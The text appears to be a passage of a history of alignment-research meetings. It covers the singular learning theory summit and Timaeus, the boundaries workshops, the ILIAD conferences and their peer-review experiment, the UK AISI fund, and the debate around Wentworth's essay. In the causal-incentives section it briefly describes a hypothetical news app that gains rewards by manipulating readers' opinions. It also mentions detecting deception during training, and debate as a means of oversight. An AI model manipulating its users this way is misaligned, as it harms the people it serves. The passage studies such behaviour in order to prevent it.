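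The format spread for a while. *AIXSU* (2019) announced a similar meeting on AI strategy at the same hotel that November, and Linsefors's second unconference moved online as *Web-TAISU* (2020) because of the pandemic. There is little sign that the 2019 participants left with a common problem to work on, and the format, which starts with an empty schedule, is not designed to give them one.

### What singular learning theory offered

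The 2023 summit, by contrast, was about a single subject, singular learning theory, which is Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives a probability to every possible setting of a model's parameters and revises the probabilities as data arrive. Classical statistics assumes that different settings produce different behavior, so the probability gathers smoothly around the best one. Neural networks violate this assumption. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out doesn't change what the network does. Other ways to change the weights without changing the behavior are less obvious, and some solutions have more of them than others.

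The theory measures this freedom with a number called the learning coefficient. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, explained a simple case to the podcast host Daniel Filan. As Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, records, if the error near a solution looks like a sum of ten squares, one for each of ten parameters, the coefficient is half of ten, or 5. If two of the parameters can vary freely without affecting the error, only eight squares remain and the coefficient is 4. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution. After a large number n of examples, the learner favors whichever kind of solution has the lowest value of approximately

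nL + λ log n

where L is the average error per example and λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose one solution has a coefficient of 4, and another has a coefficient of 5 but an error lower by 0.01. After 100 examples the second solution's accuracy is worth 1 and its extra complexity costs 4.6, so the learner prefers the simpler one. After 1,000 examples the accuracy is worth 10 and the complexity costs 6.9, and the preference has reversed. The change comes at about 650 examples, when most of the probability moves from one solution to the other. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

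If neural networks acquire their internal mechanisms in such jumps, alignment researchers could use the theory to work out when and where to look. They might even stop a training run when a mechanism for deception starts to form. However, the theorems describe an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting of the network's parameters at once. Engineers train real networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a single setting step by step, and nobody at the time of the summit knew how closely the two processes correspond.

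### The 2023 summit and the founding of Timaeus

The organizers announced a summit on singular learning theory and alignment in *Singularities against the Singularity*, as a way to introduce alignment researchers to the theory and "seed new research collaborations". It ran from 19 June to 2 July 2023. The first week consisted of online tutorials. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, invited anyone to join the live stream from the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute in Berkeley. In the second week, participants met in Berkeley for research talks and discussion. The organizers reported roughly 140 participants online and 40 in person, and over 30 hours of recorded lectures, in a funding request on Manifund, a website for charitable grants.

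Ten days after the summit ended, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden (2023) set out a research agenda in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, one phase transition at a time, much as a biologist studies an embryo. They wrote that the agenda could fail if phase transitions accounted for only a small fraction of the important structure, or happened too often to sort through. It could also fail if each transition involved most of the network, because researchers would then have to interpret the whole network again every time.

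The four had secured no money when they asked for six months of funding that July. By 22 October they had a $142,000 grant through Manifund and an organization, which *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced. They also kept meeting, at a workshop in Amsterdam in September, a hackathon in Melbourne in October and a week-long conference near Oxford in November, where the venue, Wytham Abbey, provided food and lodging. By February 2024 Timaeus had six staff and four papers, written with Murfet's group in Melbourne and several independent researchers.

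The papers supported part of the agenda. Researchers could estimate the learning coefficient accurately in simplified networks of up to 100 million parameters, and changes in the coefficient marked distinct stages in the training of a small language model. But the stages were not always fast, and Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions. Murfet said in the May 2024 interview that it was still unclear whether the prediction about phase transitions mattered for very large models. In a later review posted under the agenda, Vanessa Kosoy considered it one of the most interesting agendas in alignment but thought it made phase transitions too central. Kosoy thought the theory's potential to explain how networks generalize to new data was important enough by itself, and that the missing link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent deserved more attention.

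### How much was under way before the summit

Murfet had been working on singular learning theory for years. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) argued that it was the right mathematics for neural networks and complained that it had had little influence on deep learning theorists. A year later Murfet's student Liam Carroll completed a master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks. Carroll summarizes the thesis in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*.

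This work had no connection to alignment until Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to Murfet to ask whether the theory was relevant to it. Murfet missed the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet answered that it probably wasn't. He changed his mind after reading more about the problem and talking to a former student, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. He also came to expect AI systems that could do mathematics cheaply within decades, which made it harder to stay motivated by slow, fundamental work in pure mathematics. When Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott discussed recruiting senior academics that November, Murfet came up as an example. Ammann expected such recruitment to need workshops and conferences, though persistent correspondence had been enough to recruit Murfet.

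By the time the summit opened, Murfet had sketched a plan for applying the theory to alignment. The plan grew out of seminars in an online community he had founded. Jesse Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel had introduced the subject to alignment researchers in a series of posts. One lecture at the summit already included preliminary results on phase transitions in a small model. According to Timaeus, the first two of its four papers were mostly or entirely finished before it launched in October.

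The fourth paper, on stages of learning in small transformers, may not have needed the summit, although its authors included two Timaeus staff, two independent researchers and two Melbourne academics. The independent researchers, Carroll and Farrugia-Roberts, were both former students of Murfet's, and Hoogland had been writing about the theory before the summit. The summit probably did more for Timaeus than for any particular result. The founders began planning the organization in June 2023, the month the summit opened, and its end gave them an occasion to publish the agenda. The summit also introduced the theory to people outside Murfet's circle. Filan, who followed only the lectures, commented on a draft of the agenda and later interviewed both Murfet and Hoogland.

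Timaeus has also lasted. It was recruiting full-time researchers and engineers for April 2025, and Shallow Review lists newer papers by Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and others from the original group under *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*. So the summit's main product was a small institute with salaries and common leadership, although its staff worked remotely at first. Murfet had run an academic research group for years, but wrote in the comments under *Announcing Timaeus* that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem" and asked people who had done it for advice.

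The organizers went on to hold larger meetings. In June 2024, *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) invited researchers to a broader conference on theoretical alignment. Its topics included singular learning theory, and Murfet and Hoogland were among the first confirmed speakers. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland lists the summit, the Oxford conference and ILIAD as parts of Timaeus's outreach.

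### The boundaries workshops of 2024

In this context, a boundary is whatever separates an agent's inside from its environment. *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (Lakin, 2023) gives the examples of a bacterium's membrane, a nation's borders and a person's ability to filter the information that reaches their mind. One way to make this precise is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between inside and outside. Once the state of the blanket is known, learning more about the inside reveals nothing further about the outside. The idea appeals to alignment researchers because an AI system might respect a person by leaving the person's boundary intact, without first learning everything the person wants. Andrew Critch, who wrote a series of essays on the subject, hoped to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences.

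Chris Lakin and Evan Miyazono, founder of the nonprofit Atlas Computing, organized a first workshop in Austin, Texas, from 10 to 12 February 2024. The Foresight Institute, Blake Borgeson and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it. The workshop was nearly invitation-only, but the organizers advertised four to six places for applicants with relevant experience. Lakin lists 13 attendees, including Critch, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and David Dalrymple, known online as davidad.

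Lakin's main question was how boundaries could help with safety, but there were also narrower ones. One was how to precisely define the exceptions to a rule against crossing boundaries, since a surgeon has good reason to cut through a patient's skin. Another was how to extend Critch's definition, which depended on physical time, to logical time, the order in which conclusions follow from one another. The workshop was supposed to identify promising research directions and experiments.

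Even the concept's purpose was not fully settled. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue from shortly before the workshop, Lakin suggested that finding and protecting the world's important boundaries would achieve much of what people mean by AI safety. davidad confirmed that he mainly had in mind boundaries around beings that matter morally. He also expected the concept to help AI systems model the world at several levels of detail, for example by dividing a fluid into cells and tracking the flow between them.

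The second workshop, in Berkeley that April, was meant to turn the idea into a definite mathematical model. Few people attended both workshops, and Dalrymple could not attend the second. Many of the new participants worked in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the relations between them. On the second day, Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk related to the good regulator theorem, which holds roughly that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The participants liked the talk so much that they spent most of the remaining time on it and related ideas.

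Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) is a participant's account of what happened next. A small group wrote down every key word and symbol from Virgo's talk and found that each of them had been translating it into a different branch of mathematics. Conversations became "fraught and halting" because people were negotiating what words meant. The participant was happy to argue about the meaning of "boundary" at a workshop on boundaries, but not about "system" or "dynamics", and wanted the organizers of any future workshop to define such terms in advance. The group proposed definitions of "system", "interface" and "interaction", but still lacked definitions of "time" and "part of a system", which they needed to make sense of the talk.

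Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs a grants program, had given the organizers $40,000 for projects and workshops. Lakin had promised to return the money if the workshop produced no interesting projects to support. According to Lakin, the money paid for the April workshop, and the rest went to three small grants. Thomas Cederborg received $3,000 for work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries, Manuel Baltieri received $3,000 to travel from Japan to ILIAD, and Tushant Jha received $4,100 for a project that Lakin was not sure he could name publicly. Several participants published write-ups, and the organizers discussed another workshop. Demski and some others continued to use the idea in their own research, but no research group or common agenda seems to have come from the two meetings.

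### Why one idea led to lasting work

The boundaries organizers had their $40,000 by the time of the April workshop, while the summit's organizers finished theirs with no money secured for the next step, so early money does not explain the difference. Dalrymple was also starting a research program at ARIA, a British government funding agency, with over $74 million to spend over four years. The program had its own aims, but it was open to applications the week of the April workshop, so people interested in boundaries must have had a sympathetic funder to approach. Timaeus found funding after the summit because it had a plan and people who wanted to carry it out full-time.

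The maturity of the mathematics probably mattered much more. Watanabe had spent about 20 years proving the main theorems, and the learning coefficient gave researchers a quantity they could try to estimate in a real network. Newcomers at the summit could learn the theory from lectures, whereas the boundaries workshops had no such theory to teach because their task was to choose the definitions. A few days is a short time to do that, especially when most of the participants change between the first meeting and the second.

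Murfet's commitment is hard to separate from the theory's maturity, since Watanabe's book drew him to the subject. But a mature theory alone had not brought researchers to alignment. Murfet supplied students who already knew the mathematics and would keep working on it after the visitors left. The boundaries workshops attracted researchers of comparable standing, including Critch and Garrabrant, but most of them had other research programs to return to.

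Another meeting that month suggests that prior agreement among participants can make up for not having a finished theory, at least for modest goals. *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* (2024) describes a gathering in Berkeley on 19 April of AI scientists who had independently arrived at similar proposals for quantitative safety guarantees. They produced a position paper, which is easier than settling on a mathematical definition, but they also arrived knowing what they agreed about.

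### Meetings that leave no record

All of these cases were documented because somebody had a reason to write about them. The summit's organizers were recruiting and raising money, Lakin had a grant to account for, and the fullest description of the Blackpool meeting comes from an attendee who enjoyed it enough to plan a repeat of the beginners' workshop in California. Usually nobody would write about a retreat where 12 people talked for a weekend and then went back to their previous work, so the surviving accounts probably make small meetings look more productive than they are. Some successes also go unrecorded, because people may credit a paper to their coauthors without mentioning the weekend when they met.

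Funders' reports fill only some of the gaps. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund over about 16 months. Of these, 52 asked the fund not to publish a report on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. The figure includes grants of every kind, many of them unrelated to meetings.

Even an organization as open as Timaeus left uneven records. It put talks from the November 2023 conference near Oxford online, but its progress report has only one sentence on the two-day program it held afterwards and does not name the researchers who came. The program was meant to introduce senior researchers to long-term open problems, the kind of recruitment Ammann had thought workshops were for.

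## The ILIAD conferences, 2024 to 2026

ILIAD brings together researchers who work on different subjects for several days each summer, whereas the summit on singular learning theory and the boundaries workshops each focused on one subject. It first met from 28 August to 3 September 2024 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. About 120 people came, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, compared with thirteen at the largest of MIRI's 2013 workshops. The second meeting, ODYSSEY, ran from 25 to 29 August 2025 and drew more than 100 people. The organizers planned the third, AENEID, for 150 to 200 people from 3 to 7 August 2026. All three names come from ancient epics.

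Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel announced the first meeting with an "ecumenical" theme and the goal of finding "the True Names of AI alignment". Theorists use "True Name" for a mathematical definition of a concept that still captures what people meant even when a powerful system is trying hard to satisfy the definition. Test scores are not the True Name of learning, for example, because a school under enough pressure can raise its scores without teaching anyone much. An AI system could exploit a flawed definition of its goal far more thoroughly than a school could.

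### Who could come and who paid

Anyone could apply to the first meeting until the end of June 2024. Tickets were free, and the organizers offered help with travel and accommodation to people who needed it. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel told applicants that Lighthaven had room for 60 percent of participants to stay on site, in shared rooms. Free admission matters more in this field than in most, since many theorists work independently and have no university to pay a conference fee. Living on site probably helped too, since MIRI's staff had noticed years earlier that good conversations often happened at retreats.

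Many applicants did not get in. One had promised to make citrus sodas for everybody and had opened a prediction market on whether they would be admitted. After being rejected, the applicant said they had left some recommended books at the venue anyway. An organizer thanked them and explained that there were many more applications than places. Admissions affect an unconference more than an ordinary conference because attendees supply much of the program.

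The organizers' criteria for choosing attendees are less clear. For ODYSSEY, they encouraged applications from anyone interested in mathematical approaches to alignment, according to a copy of the conference's website in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*. Iliad, the organization behind the conferences, says in *Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* that it selects people for its training programs by "estimated mathematical strength". If the conference uses a similar standard, which is only a guess, it would favor people who can follow a talk outside their own subject and tend to exclude those with good conceptual ideas but weak mathematics.

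Open Philanthropy's support for ODYSSEY gives a rough idea of the cost. Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference* reproduces the funder's description of two grants, $326,630 in total, to Epistea, a nonprofit based in Prague. The cost per attendee depends on how many people came:

| Attendees | Grant money per person | Per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about $3,270 | about $650 |
| 120, as in 2024 | about $2,720 | about $540 |
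| 150 | about $2,180 | about $440 |

The real cost could be higher, because other donors may have contributed and some participants presumably paid for their own flights. Lighthaven may also have charged less than it costs to run. Open Philanthropy had given Lighthaven's parent organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, $7.5 million in general support in 2022 and 2023. The real cost could also be lower, because the grants may have paid for things other than the five days in Berkeley. The funder updated the total in September 2025, just after the event, so it may be closer to the actual cost than an early budget would be.

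MIRI's spending in 2025 would have paid for more than 20 conferences on this scale, but an institute also pays salaries. The people who came to ODYSSEY had to find their own salaries for the other 360 days of the year.

### What the tracks could offer one another

The 2024 announcement acknowledged that the freedom of an unconference "can be scary" and said there would also be plenty of organized sessions, including five tracks, each led by a named researcher.

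Jesse Hoogland led the track on singular learning theory. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) gives the clearest account of the theory's bearing on alignment, arguing that most alignment techniques work by shaping the data a model learns from. For example, developers who want an honest assistant train it on examples of honest answers or on people's ratings of answers for honesty. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how it behaves in new situations. Two networks might give identical answers to every training question but work differently inside, so they could answer a new question differently. Developers who control only the data therefore need a theory of how data shape structure and how structure determines behavior. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares AI today to early steam engines, which industry needed to understand scientifically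 to prevent disasters.

Paul Riechers led the track on computational mechanics, a framework that the physicist James Crutchfield pioneered. It studies what a system has to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s, flipping a fair coin to choose each digit, except that it always prints a 0 after a 1. An observer needs to remember only the last digit to predict what comes next. All histories that end in 0 lead to one forecast and all histories that end in 1 lead to another, so this process has two "causal states". With more complicated machines, an observer often cannot tell which state the machine is in and has to keep updating the probability of each one. Earlier in 2024, Adam Shai, Riechers and others had trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the output of such a machine and found that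 the network's internal activity reproduced the geometry of those changing probabilities.

Computational mechanics predicts what a good predictor should contain, and singular learning theory offers a way to detect when new structure forms, so the two fit together well. Researchers could train a network on a process whose causal states they know, and check whether the learning coefficient changes when the network starts to distinguish those states. Gietelink Oldenziel writes that people often ask about the similarities between Timaeus and Simplex, the organization where Shai and Riechers work. Both take what he calls a "fundamental science" approach, and each relies on a mathematical framework from "a bearded ur-figure", Watanabe for Timaeus and Crutchfield for Simplex.

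Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind led the track on causal incentives. Researchers in this area draw diagrams with arrows for cause and effect, and use them to work out which things an AI system would gain by influencing. For example, an app might choose news posts and receive a reward for every click. The posts can change a reader's opinions, which affect what the reader clicks on. Since a path of arrows runs from the app's choice through the reader's opinions to the reward, the app may gain by changing those opinions. Its designers could instead reward it for the clicks they would predict from the opinions the reader held at the start. No path to the reward then runs through the changed opinions, so the app gains nothing by manipulating them.

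This method needs a diagram in which somebody has already marked the agent. The agent foundations track, under the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, dealt with the prior question of what counts as an agent. Everitt and his collaborators proposed that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions had different effects. If someone reversed a robot's steering, a robot that qualifies as an agent would learn to turn the wheel the other way, whereas a stone rolling downhill has nothing to adapt. Agent foundations researchers are well placed to test this definition on awkward cases, such as a company or a program that can copy itself, and they benefit from a definition precise enough that such cases could show it is wrong.

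Only the fifth track, "How It All Fits Together", led by the independent researcher John Wentworth, was about the connections themselves. Attendance was optional, and the announcement said that participants might be interested in all of the tracks, one or two, or none.

### Whether ILIAD set common problems

In a comment under Demski's essay *Research Reflections* (2025), one organizer later wrote that the series came "from a felt sense" that research directions in the field had much more in common than people assumed. If so, an unconference is a sensible format, because people whose work is already related mostly need to meet and don't need an agenda imposed on them. The risk is that, if the organizer was wrong about the overlap, the format allows each group to give its usual talk to its usual audience.

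The essay and its comments offer some support for the organizers' hunch. At ODYSSEY, the philosopher Steve Petersen was excited about bringing together several theories of abstraction, or how a mind can leave out detail and still have useful concepts. Wentworth, Eisenstat and Petersen had each worked on one, and a fourth came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Another commenter had noticed the same few mathematical tools across the field, including in work on causal models of agents, but could not say how they might fit together. Demski also felt that his colleagues' ideas were converging, though he dates the change to a meeting at Carnegie Mellon University that spring.

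None of the three mentions singular learning theory or computational mechanics. The convergence they describe is mainly among people who study agents and concepts, and who might well have met without ILIAD. The reports also come from people who enjoyed the conference and were excited, and Demski calls the idea "only glimpsed murkily". The organizers' belief was about the field as a whole, and there is much less evidence about that.

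Many of the same people kept coming back, which makes it more likely that work on a shared problem will continue from one meeting to the next. Eight of the eleven speakers whom the organizers announced for 2024 are also on their lists of confirmed attendees for 2025, including Murfet, Garrabrant, Crutchfield and Wentworth. At the boundaries workshops, by contrast, most participants changed within two months. ODYSSEY's lists also include people from further afield, such as Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon and the Santa Fe Institute, and Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive.

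The published program became looser. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) names no track leaders and promises "participant-led programming", but it offers featured talks to people whose papers had provisionally passed review, which gave the organizers a way to highlight particular work. The topic list keeps the four technical subjects from 2024 and adds safety by debate, which had also come up at Blackpool, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check.

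The organizers kept the same format and topics for AENEID but planned for a larger crowd, according to *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026). Iliad also scheduled a three-week training course at Lighthaven immediately afterwards. It is too early to look for AENEID's results in the literature, because a paper that began as a conversation at the conference in August 2026 would probably still be a draft at the end of the year.

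All three announcements list fields, but none names a question for participants to try to answer by the end of the week. An announcement is partly an advertisement, and individual sessions may have been much more focused. Still, ILIAD seems to have served mainly to show separate research programs to people who could notice links between them. Some did notice links, and they decided for themselves whether to pursue them.

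### A conference with a funded list of problems

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, planned a conference for two months after ODYSSEY. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) announced that it was to be held in central London from 29 to 31 October, by invitation only, with some support for travel. The institute would allocate the limited places by how well people fitted the program. Geoffrey Irving, who leads the institute's alignment research, advertised the conference in an online chat for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. He was looking for specialists who might never have considered alignment, whereas the ILIAD announcements went up on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where most readers already have some interest in the subject.

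The institute had just launched a fund, the Alignment Project. It began with £15 million and backing from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic, among others, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025). The fund published problems by research area. David Africa's *Research Areas in Learning Theory* (2025) summarizes the part on learning theory, which concerns ways a system can fail to learn its intended goal, for instance because it meets situations unlike its training data or receives rewards for the wrong thing. In his message, Irving also asked for experts in software verification, who could make the computer systems that safety depends on more secure or turn mathematical results about safety into proofs that a computer can check.

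A Lean user replied, "Why complexity theory?" and Irving linked to the agenda. Part of the answer is debate, which Irving helped invent. Complexity theory studies how much time, memory or communication a task requires, and some of its best-known results are about a weak checker that questions a far more powerful prover without trusting it. Shafi Goldwasser, who sits on the fund's advisory board, helped found that line of work.

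A simple case shows how a weak judge can use two strong debaters:

1. An AI system claims that a million numbers add up to a certain total. The judge has no time to add them.
2. The system has to state a subtotal for each half of the list. The judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the total.
3. If the total is false but the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be false as well. A rival system points to that half.
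4. The first system splits the disputed half in the same way, and the two continue. After 20 rounds they have narrowed the dispute to a single number, which the judge can look up.

The judge has done 20 small additions instead of a million, and a competent opponent always defeats a false claim. Most of the questions people would want to ask a powerful AI system do not divide so neatly. After a conference, a complexity theorist could work on questions such as how far the method extends and whether an honest debater can always win without doing an impossible amount of work.

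Someone who did so might also get paid for it. The UK AI Security Institute awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the fund's first round, with up to £1 million available for each. The average award, about £450,000, is nearly twice what Open Philanthropy gave ODYSSEY. Two people who came up with a joint project at Lighthaven had to look for a funder afterwards, and might well have had to explain from the beginning why the problem mattered.

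The conference could not have influenced those first projects much. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a deadline of 15 October for full applications and scheduled decisions for between 5 and 19 November, so the proposals were already in when the conference opened. The projects were probably shaped more in the preceding four weeks, when each shortlisted applicant worked with a research sponsor to improve the application. This resembles the supervision that Open Philanthropy's advisers had found lacking at MIRI, though it lasts only a month and concerns a plan rather than research.

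The institute could set problems as MIRI's leadership once did, because it had a written list of them and money for people who took them up. It can also make the same mistake on a larger scale if its list leaves out something important. The variety of fields on the list gives some protection against this. ILIAD's format protects better against a convener's blind spots, but it leaves participants to find their own reasons to cooperate.

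### Wentworth's case for separate venues

ILIAD became part of a wider dispute nearly four months after its first meeting. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) wrote that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy. He compared them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He took the claim as given, linking to arguments for it elsewhere, and tried to explain how the field had come to work this way.

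Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He gives the example of two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, learns why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. They can see that he is making progress on something, but they cannot easily measure whether it will help humanity survive. As this repeats, most of the people left in the field end up working on easy problems. Wentworth points out that the process would look the same if the easy problems were the right ones.

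He also thinks that newcomers flinch from the hard part of a problem. They see nowhere to start, turn to something easier within seconds, and justify the switch later. He considers it useless to argue with the justification because they will find another. His remedy is to recruit people who do see somewhere to start, who in his experience are most often physicists. He thinks the work requires about the skill of a physics postdoc. In his view, the field has brought in too many ordinary undergraduates because it relies on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible.

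He cited the crowd at ILIAD as his example of the right people. They "mostly did not seem at risk of flinching away", he wrote, because they saw ways to tackle the hard problems, and many were making progress. He wanted such people to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, where colleagues would reward progress on those problems. He thought more dedicated venues could help it form faster.

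Wentworth's evidence about ILIAD is weaker than his account of selection. Bob also saw a way forward and believed he was making progress. Wentworth distinguishes the ILIAD crowd from Bob by judging that the crowd works on the important problems, but a reader who doesn't already share that judgment can't check it. A separate community would have the same difficulty. Its members would reward one another for work on what they all took to be the hard problems, with fewer people around to tell them if they were wrong.

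### Replies from people who had been there

Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but did not want the conference drawn into a culture war. He thought needless hostility would only make theory harder to advocate. He considered it silly to dismiss mainstream research wholesale, and valued work such as debate and attempts to find interpretable features inside networks. Demonstrations of alarming AI behavior might not be deep science, but he expected them to influence policy more than long conceptual essays do. He still considered theory neglected and potentially crucial, but accepted that it might arrive too late or fail altogether, and that any success would have to come through contact with ordinary, practical work.

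Adam Shai, a speaker in 2024, argued that researchers who think the mainstream approach is wrong, himself included, should show it or do better. Turning an idea into a concrete model or experiment persuades other people, and is also one of the main ways researchers find out that they have been fooling themselves with beautiful philosophy. He worried that theorists could permanently become outsiders who say interesting things but make no real progress.

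Vanessa Kosoy, another of the 2024 speakers, sided partly with Wentworth. She agreed that mainstream safety research is valuable, but expected an additional researcher to do more good working on theory because the mainstream already has many people. She thought humanity's prospects would be poor without significant theoretical progress, however much other work got done. She also considered it a valid concern that when one approach dominates a field, it becomes harder to direct talent and money to the other or to sustain a coherent discussion of it. She saw value in stating harsh truths as one sees them, but believed Wentworth could have softened his tone without losing much.

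A meeting such as ILIAD can partly address both Kosoy's concern about resources and Shai's concern about error, since theorists spend several days among people who take their problems seriously and then return to their usual workplaces. A separate, year-round community would do more for morale and recruitment but would be worse at exposing mistakes.

It is also unclear which research the separate community would include. One commenter argued that interpretability, neuroscience and singular learning theory all describe minds at too low a level, like trying to understand an operating system by watching capacitors in a memory chip. The commenter preferred to study minds in terms of the distinctions they make for their own use. Another participant objected that biologists could not have understood why children resemble their parents from the shapes of noses alone, because they also needed to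 know about genes and how the two levels relate. If the first commenter is right, the separate community would have to leave out one of ILIAD's main tracks.

Readers reassessed the essay a year later in LessWrong's annual review, where users score older posts for lasting value. One reviewer gave it −4 and said that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in the MATS mentoring program, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a correct preference for problems people can solve. The reviewer thought most of the essay was a complaint that the average researcher's taste differed from Wentworth's, and noted that people from ILIAD were split over the essay. Another reader disliked the genre of diagnosing opponents' mental failings and found "recruit smarter people to the field" an uninteresting solution.

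A more favorable reviewer gave it +4 and found its accounts of streetlighting, flinching and recruitment insightful. But the reviewer argued that people with good research taste can do great work on alignment by following their curiosity, and that defining the field by one big problem everyone must face directly is somewhat counterproductive. The same objection applies to anyone who wants ILIAD to set common problems, and it makes the loose program look more like a choice than a weakness.

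In practice the organizers have not kept the rest of the field out. Debate, which Wentworth used as his example of easy work, has been on ILIAD's list of topics since 2025. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center and Lucius Bushnaq of Goodfire, an interpretability company, were confirmed for ODYSSEY. A few weeks after that event, FAR.AI, which runs workshops for the wider field, published Hoogland's steam engine talk. But at FAR.AI's workshop in March 2026, which over 200 people attended, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from empirical work, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. Everitt, who led the causal incentives track in 2024, worked at the same company, so sharing an employer had not been enough to connect theory with experiment.

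## The Proceedings of ILIAD and the attempt at peer review

Because an audience can enjoy a conference talk without checking its argument, ILIAD's organizers wanted somebody to check. They collected papers from the 2024 conference and had the authors review one another's work. They designed a more careful process for ODYSSEY in 2025, and the experiment led to a journal.

### Why a conference took on reviewing

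Gietelink Oldenziel and Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, explained their reasons in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describing two groups with a low opinion of each other. Some academics thought alignment work was sloppy, reinvented old ideas and ignored the strongest criticism. Some alignment researchers considered academics slow, unwilling to face the hard problems and unable to abandon failed approaches. The two organizers saw substantial truth in many of these complaints. In 2016, for example, one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had complained that a MIRI paper reinvented an existing framework.

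Theorists also had no good place to publish. A post on the Alignment Forum appears at once and can attract comments within hours, but only the most popular posts get a close expert reading. At a journal, a referee reads the whole paper, but review takes months and the referee may not know why an alignment problem matters. The organizers wanted papers to be read as carefully as at a journal and published as quickly as on the forum.

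They also believed that a first conference followed by a journal had started or sped up several fields, including game theory and cybernetics. They gave no evidence for this, and the history only partly supports it. Cybernetics did form around a series of conferences that the Macy Foundation sponsored from 1946, and the foundation published transcripts of the later ones. Game theory owes more to a book that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, and the *International Journal of Game Theory* did not begin until 1971. Most established fields have both conferences and journals, as do many that achieved little, so the precedent gives some reason to try the idea but little reason to expect it to work.

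### The first issue

Several people warned the organizers that a journal or proceedings would take an enormous amount of work, but the organizers went ahead and released nine workshop papers in April 2025. They said this was more than eight months after the conference, called the delay "silly", and said the maximum should be two months.

The organizers listed more faults than successes. They had no experience of running reviews, and the work became a burden because it was nobody's main priority. They had randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. If the papers had been split evenly among the conference's four technical subjects, random assignment would have left more than half of them without a reviewer from their own subject. The organizers also found it harder than expected to apply a consistent standard.

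The organizers received enough submissions, which had been their main uncertainty, and thought the overall quality was good. The number of submissions is solid evidence that theorists wanted somewhere to send their papers. The organizers' opinion of the quality is weaker evidence, because they had chosen the papers themselves, partly on the advice of reviewers who didn't know the subject.

### How the second issue was supposed to work

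For ODYSSEY, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel treated researchers' time as the scarce resource. They thought a journal wastes much of that time when reviewers study a paper for days and readers learn only that the editor accepted it. Their new process had five steps:

1. Authors submit a manuscript in any format. The editors post it publicly on OpenReview, a website for managing reviews, and anyone may send in an unsolicited review.
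2. Reviewers, whose names the authors do not know, each write a first report.
3. Having submitted a report, a reviewer can read the other reports and the authors' replies. Reviewers, authors and editor then discuss the paper in private.
4. If the editor accepts the paper, one reviewer writes an abstract to appear next to the authors' own. It can draw on any of the reviews, and the authors have to accept it. Any of the reviewers may sign it.
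5. The editor pays about $200 for a useful review and about $400 for an unusually good one, whether or not it is favorable. The writer of the reviewer's abstract gets about $100 more.

Reviewers write their first reports separately, which makes it harder for them to just agree with whoever spoke first. Their discussion is private so that they can be frank. The editors would not host public comments because they lacked the people to moderate them. One reader wanted the website to link to discussions elsewhere. Riedel liked this as an option for authors, but did not want the editors to have to decide which discussions were worth reading.

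The soft submission deadline was 25 June and the conference opened on 25 August, within the target of two months. Authors could publish the same paper elsewhere before or afterwards, so they risked little by trying an unproven venue.

The payments would not have cost much. The organizers said the Proceedings had about 25 submissions. Two paid reviews for each would cost $10,000 if all 50 reviews were useful and $20,000 if all were excellent. Abstracts would add $100 per accepted paper, or at most $2,500. If half of the reviews were excellent and the editor accepted ten papers, the total would be $16,000, or about 5 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave for ODYSSEY. This estimate excludes software, typesetting and the editors' own time, which had been the main burden in the first year.
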